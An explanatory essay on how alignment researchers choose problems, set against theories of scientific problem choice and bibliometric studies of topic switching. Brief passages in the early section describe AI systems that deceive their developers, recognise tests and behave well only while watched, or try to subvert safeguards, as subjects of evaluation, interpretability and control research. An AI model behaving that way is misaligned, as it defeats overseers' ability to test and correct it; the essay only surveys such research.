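# How alignment researchers choose problems, compared with theories of scientific problem choice

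## What problem choice is, and who does alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what their developers and users intend. The field is young, and small compared with the industry whose products it studies, and its members disagree about which problems they should work on. Philosophers, sociologists and economists call this kind of decision problem choice, and have studied it in physics, biology, mathematics and other sciences.

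### Choosing a question and accepting an answer

Problem choice is deciding which question to work on, whereas theory choice is deciding which answer to accept, for instance whether the continents move, given the evidence from the sea floor. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman compared the two in the late 1970s in an article titled "Theory Choice and Problem Choice in Science". Her colleagues had long paid less attention to problem choice than to other matters. Zuckerman (1989) argued in *The Other Merton Thesis* that readers had separated two parts of Robert Merton's 1938 study of seventeenth-century English science, a founding book of her discipline. The part on Puritanism became famous as "the Merton thesis", while the part on how scientists' interests shifted among sciences and problems had much less influence. According to Kleiner (1993), in *A Methodology for Problem Choice*, philosophers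 also generally neglect the principles behind problem choice, even though every scientist who makes decisions about a research programme has to choose problems.

A case from biology shows how separate the two decisions can be. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, asked why nobody showed before 1946 that bacteria recombine their genes, a form of sex, although the experiment was technically feasible by 1908. Joshua Lederberg had made the discovery himself, with the biochemist Edward Tatum. Earlier bacteriologists had hardly asked the question, let alone weighed the evidence and rejected the idea. In the 1870s Ferdinand Cohn had classed all bacteria as "fission fungi", organisms that reproduce only by splitting. After Robert Koch introduced his pure-culture method in 1881, his successors learned to treat variation in a culture as contamination. Experiments on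 variation gained a reputation for error, and careful researchers avoided them. Medical bacteriologists cared about disease and geneticists about larger organisms, so neither discipline took up the question. Lederberg arrived in Tatum's laboratory in March 1946 and observed recombination early in May. Zuckerman and Lederberg admit that calling a discovery late is a conjecture made in hindsight, but technical difficulty does not easily explain why a question that took two months to answer was neglected for decades.

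Scientists also have to decide whether to develop a theory that is still unproven. *Scientific Promise* (2026) points out that a theory's performance can be seen only after somebody has worked on it, so the decision to start cannot rest on performance. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, separates a theory's success, meaning how well it explains things now, from its "pursuit-worthiness". A research programme can deserve pursuit because it poses significant questions, even if it has answered none of them. Drawing on cases from astronomy, geology and genetics, Lichtenstein argues that scientists who appear to disagree about which theory is best often disagree about which questions matter, or about which theory will do better later on. The same distinction applies to alignment, where almost every approach is unproven and two researchers can agree on what a method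 has achieved so far but disagree about whether anyone should work on it next.

### One researcher, a field, an institution

Problem choice happens at three levels, and the most familiar is one researcher picking a project. *How to choose a good scientific problem* (2009), a short guide for biologists, says that scientists seldom discuss openly how to do this. Newcomers have to learn by watching their teachers, and some choose whatever will get them a paper in a valued journal and then a job.

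Somebody else often chooses a researcher's problem. In *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology*, Rappa and Debackere (1991) surveyed 720 researchers in neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, soon after the field had recovered from a long period of disrepute. Among the academics in the sample, nearly 70 per cent of the pioneers, who had joined before the field was respectable, were students when they started, compared with about 54 per cent of later arrivals. Pioneers reported more intellectual interest in the subject and cared less about funding or the opinions of leading researchers. Students in general, though, readily let a supervisor pick their problem. The survey reached only people who were publishing on neural networks in 1988 and 1989, so it missed any pioneer who had given up.

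A researcher's position also affects which problems they can take on. Lederberg was a medical student with no doctoral thesis to finish, and Tatum had other projects running, so both could risk a project that was unlikely to succeed. The odds were low because, with the techniques of 1946, only about 5 per cent of strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* show recombination.

At the level of a whole field, thousands of such decisions add up to a pattern that nobody chose. Li, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Do Mathematicians, Economists and Biomedical Scientists Trace Large Topics More Strongly Than Physicists?*, measured one such pattern. They sorted papers into topics by official subject codes and asked how the number of new papers on a topic depends on the number *k* that it already has. Their measure T(*k*) is the share of new papers that fall in topics of size *k*, divided by the share of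 topics that have that size. They fitted the curve

T(*k*) ∝ *k*^α

where α = 0 would mean that size makes no difference and α = 1 that new papers arrive in proportion to old ones. Outside the top journals, α was 0.45 in biomedicine, 0.64 in economics, 0.73 in physics and 0.92 in mathematics. With the physics value, a topic ten times as large as another draws about 5.4 times as many new papers. Papers in top journals had a lower α in all four disciplines.

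The result for mathematics surprised Li and colleagues, since mathematicians often say that they follow their own interests. It does not prove that mathematicians choose topics because they are popular, since large topics may be large because they are valuable, and nobody has an objective measure of scientific value to test this. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) found a comparable preference for the familiar in biomedical chemistry, where about 86 per cent of the links that papers drew between chemicals were already in the literature. The study counted only published work, so risky projects that failed do not appear.

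At the remaining level, that of institutions, funders, employers, mentors and published lists of problems shape what many researchers work on. This is called agenda setting. *Governing Science* (Gläser and Laudel, 2016) reviews studies that look for effects of particular policies on the content of research. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews work on all three levels and finds it scattered over several disciplines.

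Problem choices that make sense for each scientist can still leave gaps in science as a whole. Geneticists had good reason to prefer organisms whose offspring were easy to observe, and bacteriologists had good reason to prefer studying diseases, so nobody studied how bacteria reproduce.

### What alignment researchers do

Arb Research's annual catalogue, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), covers technical research meant to stop future AI systems from doing serious unintended harm. Most statistics about the field are for AI safety, which is somewhat broader than alignment.

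Researchers worry most about superintelligent systems, which would surpass the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system, so nobody can test one. Experiments on current models provide evidence about weaker systems, and people can still catch many of those systems' mistakes. Testing might stay difficult even after stronger systems arrive, because people would struggle to judge work they could not follow, and a system able to recognise a test could behave well until the test ended.

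Most alignment research falls into a few kinds. The largest is training methods, which Arb Research calls "iterative alignment". Developers adjust a model's outputs, mainly after its initial training on a large body of text, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Evaluation measures what a model can do and how it behaves, sometimes in staged situations that give it a reason to misbehave. Interpretability studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, for example to look for signs of deception that the output does not reveal.

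Other researchers study how to oversee AI systems that are more capable than their overseers. In one proposal, two AI systems debate a question before a human judge and expose flaws in each other's arguments, so that the judge doesn't need to be able to answer the question alone. Researchers in a related area, AI control, assume that a model is trying to subvert its safeguards and study how developers could still get useful work out of it. Agent foundations is mathematical work on what goals, beliefs and rational choice are for an artificial agent, and much of it involves no experiments on existing models.

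### How many people, and where they work

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy, compared with about 100 before. The technical figure is an estimate of the combined staff of some 70 organisations, based largely on their websites. It leaves out a number of Chinese groups and people who do similar research without the safety label, especially in universities.

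The same estimate sorts people by their organisation's main specialty, which gives about 120 in interpretability, about 100 in evaluation and 8 in agent foundations. The agent foundations count is low because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest employer in that specialty, left it in 2024. The sorting is crude. All 40 people listed for the AI company Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, whatever they work on.

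Arb Research counts more than 500 full-time staff working on iterative alignment alone, because it includes the teams that tune models at most of the large AI companies. Whether those people are alignment researchers depends partly on whether one expects their methods to also work on far stronger systems. If the methods won't, training a chatbot to follow instructions is mostly product development.

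A count of academic papers gives a third picture. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword, then filtered the results with a language model. They found 2,874 papers that dealt with safety and had no overlap with AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased decisions. By the same test, 9,634 people counted as purely safety authors, but only 1,233 of them had written two or more papers in the collection. For most of the others, safety may have been a single project. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within either the safety community or the ethics community.

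Full-time alignment researchers work in companies, non-profits, universities and a few government bodies. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, each run several safety teams. Anthropic has separate teams for areas including interpretability, control, evaluation and oversight. But safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of staff at each of the five large companies in Arb Research's comparison. The non-profits include Redwood Research, which specialises in control, and METR, which specialises in evaluation. Britain's AI Security Institute had about 50 technical safety staff in 2025, while most university groups had ten or fewer. A lab does not necessarily choose the problems its researchers work on. Arb Research quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying of his own researchers that "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". Outside the labs,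 philanthropic funders and published agendas also influence which problems researchers choose.

*Methodology*, the companion page to the review, puts the field's growth at around 20 per cent a year. At that rate, the field would have grown from 600 in 2025 to a little over 700 in 2026. The review sorts the field into about 70 research agendas and links to about 800 papers and posts, up from about 300 the year before, though part of the increase came from a more thorough search. Its compilers concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about. Someone who spent the year trying to put a confused question into workable form would probably not appear in the review.

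### How alignment may differ from an ordinary science

The goal of alignment research comes from outside the field. A physicist who gets nowhere with one question can usually take up another, and physics still gains. Alignment researchers have less room to do this, because people need advanced AI to do what they intend, whether or not the problems in the way are pleasant to work on. Solving many related problems does not make up for leaving a necessary one unsolved, though people disagree about which problems are necessary. Engineers and many medical researchers are in a similar position.

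Alignment research may also have a deadline. Gregor Mendel's discovery of the laws of heredity went unnoticed for 35 years, and biologists discovered bacterial recombination almost four decades after they could first have looked for it. Biology recovered from both delays, but an alignment method that arrives after the systems it was meant for could be useless. In Arb Research's comparison, company leaders' stated dates for the full automation of AI research range from mid-2027 to 2035. Those leaders have a commercial interest in the subject and could easily be wrong. But even an uncertain deadline affects which problems are worth starting, because a twenty-year programme is useful only if it finishes in time.

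Researchers also disagree on a test of success. In July 1946 Lederberg and Tatum presented their results to critics at a Cold Spring Harbor symposium, and follow-up experiments came immediately afterwards. No experiment on a current model could show in the same way that a method will work on a superintelligent one. Arb Research summarises the reasoning behind iterative alignment as a series of assumptions, including that progress is generally smooth, that models learn broadly human concepts, and that a model would find it hard to deceive people without practice. Researchers who accept these assumptions can count each better-behaved model as a step towards aligning a superintelligent one, while those who doubt them will see little more than a better product.

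These features make it uncertain how much alignment researchers can learn from other sciences about three questions. Does choosing problems that look solvable draw the field away from its hardest ones? How does competition for credit, especially credit for publishing first, affect which problems researchers choose? Should a few bodies or many independent researchers set the agenda?

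## The criteria: importance, tractability and neglect

Alignment researchers and other scientists have written down rules for choosing problems. The best-known rule in alignment is to compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much progress extra work is likely to bring) and neglect (how little work others already do). The rule comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Holden Karnofsky developed the rule around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy.

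### The formula, with numbers

In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned the rule into a formula, which the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra dollar)

The factors, from left to right, are importance, tractability and neglect. The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. The unit can also be researchers or working hours instead of dollars.

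In this invented example, two alignment problems are equally important. One is fairly easy and already receives $100 million a year. The other is a tenth as tractable and receives $2 million a year. A donor has $100,000 to give.

| | Crowded, easier problem | Nearly empty, harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| Units of good per 1% solved | 100 | 100 |
| % solved per 1% more resources | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| % more resources from $100,000 | 0.1 | 5 |
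| Units of good from $100,000 | 5 | 25 |

The harder problem is a tenth as tractable as the crowded one but has a fiftieth of the money, so the donor does five times as much good there. If it were only a hundredth as tractable, the same gift would do half as much good as it would on the crowded problem, and the donor should choose the crowded one. The decision depends on an estimate of tractability, which nobody can measure well for a problem that few people have tried.

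The actual head counts in alignment are also uneven, with about 120 people in interpretability and 8 in agent foundations in 2025. One more researcher would increase interpretability's head count by 0.8 per cent and that of agent foundations by 12.5 per cent. If the two specialties were equally important, interpretability would have to be about 15 times as tractable to be the better choice for that person, and many interpretability researchers might say that it is.

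The formula works best when each doubling of resources solves about the same share of a problem. In the example, a doubling would solve about 35 per cent of the easier problem and 3.5 per cent of the harder one. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives an exception, a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each dollar removes about as much as the last, so it hardly matters how much the owner has already spent. The claim in the title matters for alignment because, if tractability rarely varies more than a hundredfold, a problem with a thousandth of the usual staff will nearly always look like a good choice.

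*Against neglectedness* argues that the 80,000 Hours version gives neglect too much weight. One reason to agree is that returns sometimes increase at first. A new specialty may need several people who can check each other's work before any of them makes progress, in which case the first recruit achieves almost nothing. The formula also breaks down when nobody works on a problem, because any addition is then an infinite percentage increase. Some effective altruists avoid this by defining tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar and treating neglect as one of the factors that affect it.

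People who agree on the formula can still disagree about the estimates that go into it. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, effective altruists mostly choose between broad causes, such as global health and AI safety, by importance. Within a cause, they tend to argue about tractability, sometimes viciously.

### Working backwards, comparative advantage and taste

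The formula ranks problems that somebody has already listed. To find candidates, researchers can work backwards from the outcome they want, which gives them a theory of change, a stated chain of steps from the research to the outcome. Suppose the aim is that no company releases a model that deceives its developers. The developers then need a test for deception that works even on a model that recognises tests. That may require reading the model's internal activity, and checking those readings requires known cases of deception, which a researcher could start work on immediately.

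Every step in such a chain can fail. If there are four independent steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is 24 per cent. Writing the steps down at least shows which one is weakest.

In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, recommends a looser criterion: researchers should have an intuitive story about what they are looking for, even if it turns out to be wrong. Without one, he argues, they may catalogue patterns and lose sight of the goal. His example is a project on whether neural networks that divide into separate modules also tolerate many changes to their internal settings. The story was that one can rearrange the inside of a module freely as long as its outputs stay the same. Commenters soon objected that the same reasoning seems to apply to a network that is one big module.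 Another commenter warned that a researcher who accepts any story at all gets no guidance from having one.

Comparative advantage is a rule for dividing problems among people. Suppose that in a year Ana could produce 8 useful results in interpretability or 4 in agent foundations, while Ben could produce 6 or 1. Ana is better at both, but if each specialty needs one of them and all results are equally valuable, she should take agent foundations, because the pair would then produce 10 results instead of 9. So researchers need to know both what they are good at and what others would do in their place. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have used this idea to choose projects.

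Some researchers instead follow curiosity, or what they call taste. The biologist Uri Alon recommends this in *How to choose a good scientific problem*. He tells scientists to distinguish their inner voice from the louder opinions of colleagues, and to trust questions that keep coming back for months or years. He also suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. This takes fashion and prestige out of the decision, but it is an odd test for an alignment project because it also ignores how a solution could help other people.

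Alon believes that self-motivated research is better, but he supports this with experience rather than data. Taste may still include knowledge that a formula leaves out. Wentworth admits that he cannot easily put all his intuitions about good projects into words, and thinks his written principles capture about 80 per cent of the value. Pierson (2022) takes the opposite side from Alon and argues that academics often treat two projects that will publish equally well as equally worthwhile, even though one might change many lives and the other might never be used. She wants researchers to discuss a project's likely effect on the world before they start.

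### Rules from the older sciences

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce treated problem choice as a matter of economics in his 1879 "Note on the Theory of the Economy of Research". Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, says that one could even call the note the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. In another text, *Economy of Research*, Peirce reasoned that as knowledge of a subject becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises ever more slowly and its cost ever faster. He concluded that investigators should begin with the study that offers the best return for its cost. Once that return falls to what a second study would offer at its start, they should pursue both at rates that keep their returns equal, and then add a third in the same way.

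Peirce's rule shows when to stop moving people to a neglected problem. If each doubling of resources solves a constant share of a problem, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to

importance × tractability / resources already spent

The next dollar does the same amount of good on every problem when spending on each is proportional to its importance times its tractability. In the example with two problems, that product is ten times larger for the crowded one, so it should get ten times the money. That means about $92.7 million of the $102 million available should go to the crowded problem and $9.3 million to the other. Funders should therefore move only about $7.3 million from the crowded problem to the other, and most researchers should stay where they are.

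Peirce also considered kinds of knowledge that are useful only in combination, and argued that investigators should then pursue even the least profitable kind until it yields little or nothing more. His reasoning applies to alignment if success requires both a way to state what people want from an AI system and a way to check that the system is doing it. Suppose the chances of solving these two problems are 90 and 10 per cent, so that the chance of solving both is 9 per cent. Adding five percentage points to the higher chance raises this to 9.5 per cent, while adding five points to the lower one raises it to 13.5 per cent. Someone who scored the two problems separately would miss this difference. The formula can account for it only if each problem's importance depends on progress on the other.

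Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963) for governments. United States government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and Weinberg expected that officials would have to choose between whole fields. He proposed two internal criteria, which only a field's own experts can judge: whether the field is ready for exploitation and whether its scientists are competent. His three external criteria concern why anyone should pursue the field. Technological merit means that the research serves a technological end already judged worthwhile, scientific merit that it sheds light on neighbouring sciences, and social merit that it serves human welfare.

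Weinberg considered the external criteria more important, and did not trust specialists to apply them. On a panel drawn from a single field, he complained, "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". He proposed adding people from neighbouring fields. Judging technological merit involves reasoning backward from a goal, as a theory of change does. For example, anyone who wants to build breeder reactors must first measure how many neutrons the fuel gives off. Weinberg knew that research with no technological aim sometimes leads to useful technology, as it did with the laser, but he thought this was the exception.

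He then graded five fields. Molecular biology earned an A+ for scientific merit and did well on almost everything else. High-energy physics had excellent people and plenty to do, but it rated poorly on all three external criteria and absorbed talent that other sciences needed. Weinberg rated nuclear energy, his own field, highly and admitted his bias. The behavioural sciences had able people and great relevance to human life, but in *Criteria for scientific choice I, II* he doubted that behavioural scientists saw clearly how to attack their important problems, and he thought it right that their budget was small. An official who graded alignment this way might well also judge it important but too unclear about how to attack its problems to deserve a large budget.

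In Weisskopf and Weinberg, *Two Open Letters* (1964), the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria but objected to how Weinberg had used them against high-energy physics.

Other scientists put more weight on whether a problem can be solved. The immunologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble" in the 1960s, and thought that good scientists study the most important problems they believe they can solve. In a 1986 talk, published as *You and Your Research* (Hamming, 2008), the mathematician Richard Hamming went further and argued that a problem is important only if researchers have a reasonable way to attack it. He therefore did not count time travel, teleportation and antigravity as important, though he called them outstanding problems in physics, and nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there. He explained: "It's not the consequence that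 makes a problem important." In his experience, the best scientists keep 10 to 20 important problems in mind and drop everything else when they find a new idea for attacking one of them.

Hamming's evidence comes mostly from watching and reading about people who succeeded. He conceded that he had never dared to ask those who hadn't succeeded whether the effort had been worth it. His stories would not include someone who kept 20 great problems in mind for a whole career but never found a workable approach to any of them.

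Alignment researchers have used Hamming's name for a rule rather different from his own. Wentworth tells them to "tackle the Hamming problems", meaning the hard parts of alignment, such as understanding what goes on inside neural networks. He complains that many researchers avoid these, most often by proposing to leave them to some future AI. Wentworth thinks a problem that seems fairly solvable is probably not one of the hard parts, whereas Hamming thought a problem was not yet important if nobody could see how to attack it, and that one should work on something else while waiting for an opening. A commenter asked Wentworth what to do if a hard part is impossible, and suggested trying to prove that it is, because in theoretical computer science such a proof often shows how to restate the question.

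Alon's method leaves more room for hard problems. He plots each candidate problem by its feasibility, measured by things like the expected time to finish, and its interest, meaning the expected gain in knowledge. A scientist crosses out every problem that another one beats on both measures. The remaining problems form a Pareto front, where choosing a more feasible problem means choosing a less interesting one. The right place on the front changes during a career. A new graduate student needs an easy problem to gain confidence, while the head of a new laboratory may want a grand challenge that divides into smaller projects. Alon makes newcomers to his group wait three months before they commit to a problem.

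A nearly hopeless problem can remain a candidate on Alon's chart if it is the most interesting one there. In the effective altruism formula, the same problem would score close to zero unless it were also extremely important or neglected.

### Kuhn on puzzles and urgency

The historian Thomas Kuhn tried to explain why scientists prefer solvable problems. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he argued that most research is "normal science", in which a community takes certain past achievements, its paradigm, as models of good work and solves puzzles within that framework. A puzzle need not be important, but it must have an assured solution and rules about what counts as one. Kuhn compared a problem without an assured solution to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two boxes. He gave a cure for cancer and a lasting peace as examples of pressing problems that may not be puzzles.

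Scientists use a paradigm to identify problems they can assume to be solvable, but it can cut them off from socially important problems that do not fit. Kuhn thought normal science seems to advance so fast partly because its practitioners take on problems that they should be able to solve if they are clever enough. He added that scientists write for colleagues who share their standards, so they need not choose a problem because society urgently wants it solved. Engineers, many doctors and most theologians do have to work on urgent problems, whether or not they have the tools to solve them. Social scientists also tend to justify their choices by social importance. Kuhn asked which group one would expect to solve problems faster, but he gave no figures and left the answer to the reader.

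Alignment researchers choose problems by urgency, and their field lacks most of what Kuhn thought makes normal science quick, so on his account they should make slow progress. Nobody can assure them that systems far more capable than people can be aligned, and they have not agreed on what would count as success. Their audience includes company executives, funders and governments as well as colleagues.

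Parts of the field look much more like normal science. A team that trains a chatbot to refuse harmful requests knows roughly what a solution will look like and can measure how close it is. More than 500 people do this kind of work. Kuhn would have expected researchers to gather there, but the numbers are weak evidence for his explanation, because AI companies would pay for better-behaved products whatever their researchers preferred. His claim about speed is also hard to test, because he was comparing how many problems each group solves, and a field could solve many puzzles without getting closer to its goal.

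Kuhn's contrast also doesn't distinguish between choosing a goal and choosing problems within it. A researcher can choose the goal for its urgency and the problems according to the tools available, as cancer researchers have done. Doctors now cure most children with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, which was nearly always fatal when Kuhn wrote, although nobody has found a cure for cancer in general. The importance, tractability and neglect formula combines urgency and tools in a similar way. It is uncertain whether alignment, like cancer, divides into parts that are worth solving on their own. A cure for one cancer saves lives even if the others remain incurable, but half of a method for controlling a superintelligent system may be of very little use.

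Time is another difference. For much of the eighteenth century, astronomers could not derive the Moon's observed motion from Newton's laws. Some proposed changing the law of gravity, but most left it alone, and in 1750 one astronomer found how to derive the motion from the existing law. Astronomers had decades to work on a puzzle they trusted to have an answer, whereas alignment researchers may have less time and less reason to trust that their problems can be solved.

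### Where the criteria conflict

Almost all these writers tell researchers to consider whether they can make progress. Weinberg's readiness for exploitation, Hamming's reasonable attack and Alon's feasibility are all close to what effective altruists call tractability. When tractability is low, Hamming and Medawar would set the problem aside for the time being, whereas in the effective altruists' formula enough importance or neglect can make up for it. There is a separate dispute over whether setting such problems aside leads alignment astray.

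They also disagree about what makes a problem important. For Alon, it is new knowledge that the scientist finds fascinating. For effective altruists, it is the good that a solution would do, so a beautiful result that helps nobody is unimportant. Weinberg wanted both, but held that society doesn't owe scientists support just because they enjoy their work. In his second essay, from 1964, he argued that applied research should compete for money with other ways of reaching the same end. For example, a government that wanted to slow population growth in India could pay for research on fertility or distribute existing contraceptives. By the same reasoning, alignment research should compete with laws that restrict dangerous AI systems, as well as with other research.

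Neglect has the least support of the three criteria among the older writers. Weinberg thought that molecular biology, already the most successful field on his list, should get as much public money as it could absorb. He wanted to keep the behavioural sciences' budget small because they lacked fruitful starting points, so he did not see their lack of funding as a reason to give them more. Scientists can also read neglect as a warning, since a problem may be neglected because capable people tried it and gave up. Effective altruists who count an empty field as an opportunity have to rule that out first. Sometimes they can. For example, the bacteriologists who overlooked bacterial sex had hardly asked whether bacteria mate.

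Who judges may matter as much as the criteria. Sauermann found that when ordinary citizens rated the social impact of proposed research projects, they concentrated on how important the problem was and paid less attention to whether the project could solve it. Weinberg's specialists had the opposite weakness. They knew who could do good work but took the value of their own field for granted.

### What researchers say moves them

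All of these are rules about how people ought to choose. Nelson (2024) asked how well such rules match researchers' own motives in *The micro-dynamics of scientific choice*. He collected criteria from scholarly and popular writing and surveyed 409 researchers who had published in major public administration and public policy journals. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike, he found three motives: personal gain, the topic's importance to society, and intellectual interest.

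The survey's three criteria only partly match those that philosophers and policy scholars recommend. They include societal importance, but also personal gain, which no theorist puts forward as a reason to prefer one problem to another. They don't include tractability or neglect. The survey covers only people who study government and relies on what they were willing to say about themselves, so it may well understate how much career concerns influence their choices.

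Nelson concludes that ideal criteria will influence individual choices only if somebody translates them into terms that appeal to researchers' personal interests. If alignment researchers are at all similar, a funder who wants people to work on a neglected problem will have to make doing so a sensible career move, whatever the problem's value to the world under the formula.

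## What scientists do in practice: familiar topics and the cost of moving

Surveys such as Nelson's report what researchers say about their motives, while publication records show what they went on to study. Xiang and colleagues list the discrepancy between the two as a gap in the literature. Their review also describes a disagreement over whether scientists pick the topics that bring the greatest rewards or mostly continue their own past work and follow the people around them. Many of the largest measurements come from biomedicine and physics, where databases cover decades of papers.

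### The rewards of new work

Foster and colleagues tested whether biomedical chemists are rewarded for new work. They took about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, an American database of medical research, and linked two chemicals in a network whenever one article mentioned both. An article could repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical new to the network, which they called a jump. Between 1983 and 2008, new links between known chemicals made up 12.4 per cent of published links, and jumps made up 1.8 per cent.

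These shares hardly changed, although the number of chemicals in the database grew about tenfold. In 1983 there were 22 possible new links for every known one, and by 2008 there were 188. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly ignored new opportunities. But most pairs of chemicals probably have no interesting relationship, and nobody knows how many of the untried links were worth trying.

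New work did earn more attention when it succeeded. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average in the three years after publication, compared with 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for articles with a new chemical. The rarer strategies also had more variable results. A scientist who cares only about citations should therefore compare

expected citations = chance of publication × average citations if published

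On these figures, a project that seeks a new link is worth choosing if its chance of publication is at least 76 per cent of a conservative project's chance. For a jump, the threshold is 65 per cent. So if conservative projects are published 80 per cent of the time, a new link needs a 61 per cent chance and a jump needs 52 per cent. Foster and colleagues think risky projects are unlikely to reach these thresholds, which would make repetition the better choice for someone who wants a steady career. This is a judgement, since the database contains no failed projects. Three years may also be too short to measure the rewards of unusual work.

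Some scientists take the risk anyway, perhaps in the hope of exceptional recognition. Foster and colleagues collected about 241,000 articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes and found that prizewinners introduced new chemicals more often than typical scientists did. But that group excludes people who took the same risks and won no prize. Foster and colleagues leave open whether high achievers start more risky projects, have better foresight or are luckier.

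### Caution and the speed of a field

Even if repetition is sensible for one scientist, it may slow everyone's progress. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) studied this with a similar network built from millions of biomedical articles published over 30 years. They found that scientists mostly explored around a few central, important molecules. Their measure of efficiency, as the science writer Philip Ball explains in *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation*, is the number of experiments a community performs before it has found a given share of the links known today.

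In this model, a strategy is a rule for choosing which molecules to test together next. The researchers tried thousands of strategies on a supercomputer, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015). As a field matured, the efficient strategies became riskier and involved testing more distant pairs of molecules, while real scientists became more cautious.

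Suppose a protein interacts with 50 others. At first, almost any experiment on it is likely to find something new, so it makes sense for many biologists to study it. Once they know 45 of its partners, most further experiments will repeat old results or fail, and the community would learn more by studying other proteins. Individual biologists may still have good reason to keep working on the same one. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* (2018), a later paper from the same research programme, notes that a popular drug or mechanism was more likely than a neglected one to prove useful in a new context.

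Ball describes the conservative choices as far from optimal, but the comparison has limits. The simulations searched for links that scientists had eventually found, so they could not show whether a bold strategy would discover anything still unknown. The measure also counts all links equally, although some may lead to treatments and others to nothing. Part of the inefficiency may come less from caution than from unpublished failures, which other scientists then repeat.

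### How far researchers move

A cautious researcher might still cover a lot of ground over a whole career. Jia, Wang and Szymanski (2017), in *Quantifying patterns of research interest evolution*, studied 14,715 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals between 1976 and 2009. The journals' subject codes divide physics into 67 main topics. For each physicist, Jia and colleagues counted how often each topic appeared in the first eight papers and in the last eight, which gave two lists of numbers, *g*₁ and *g*₂. They then calculated

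*J* = 1 − (*g*₁ · *g*₂) / (‖*g*₁‖ ‖*g*₂‖)

where *J* is 0 if the mix of topics stayed the same and 1 if the early and late papers had no topic in common. For example, a physicist who begins entirely in superconductivity and ends with equal amounts of superconductivity and magnetism has a *J* of about 0.29.

The share of physicists fell exponentially as *J* rose. Most had changed topics little, and a very few had moved to completely different ones. To find out why, Jia and colleagues altered the publication records and measured *J* again. When they replaced each physicist's topics with random ones, most physicists appeared to have changed a great deal, which suggests that they normally move to related topics. When they shuffled the order of each physicist's papers, large changes became rarer than in the real records. Physicists tend to continue with what they studied recently and seldom return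 to older topics, so their work gradually moves away from where it started.

Jia and colleagues imitated this drift with a "seashore walk" model, which doesn't assume that scientists plan anything. A scientist wanders along a beach, stepping left or right at random, and publishes a paper for each shell found. Some spots have many shells and most have none, and shells close together represent similar topics. The simulated scientists never consider importance or reward, yet their values of *J* are distributed much like those of real physicists. So the gradual pattern by itself is not evidence that scientists choose their problems well or badly.

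How much scientists appear to change topics also depends on how finely the subject is divided. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) describes another study of American Physical Society papers, in which Aleta and colleagues followed 103,246 physicists. They found that most gradually reached entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area. A move from one kind of superconductor to another counts as a change only if the classification separates the two, which may explain why this finding seems to contradict that of Jia and colleagues.

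Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, asked whether scientists who switch more also publish more. The most productive scientists switched less than average in the first 12 years of their careers, but more later. The early pattern doesn't prove that switching harms young scientists. As Zeng and colleagues point out, someone may switch because the first topic was dull or too hard to make progress on.

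### The pivot penalty

Moving far from earlier work appears to reduce a researcher's impact. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared millions of papers and patents with the researchers' earlier work and found that the further they had moved, the less impact their new work had. Hill, Yin and colleagues call this the pivot penalty. It appears across fields and career stages, among more and less productive researchers, and under different arrangements for collaboration and funding. It also affected researchers who turned to COVID-19. Because an outside event drew them to the topic, failure in their old topics is a less likely explanation for the penalty in this case.

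An anonymous review of an earlier version, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praises the data but suggests other explanations. Rewards for a pivot may arrive later, and journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also questions the analysis's use of journals rather than fields and thinks the paper neglects the benefits of pivoting. Those benefits matter a great deal for a field with a practical goal. A virologist's first paper on a new virus might help more patients than a hundredth paper on a familiar one, even if it gains fewer citations.

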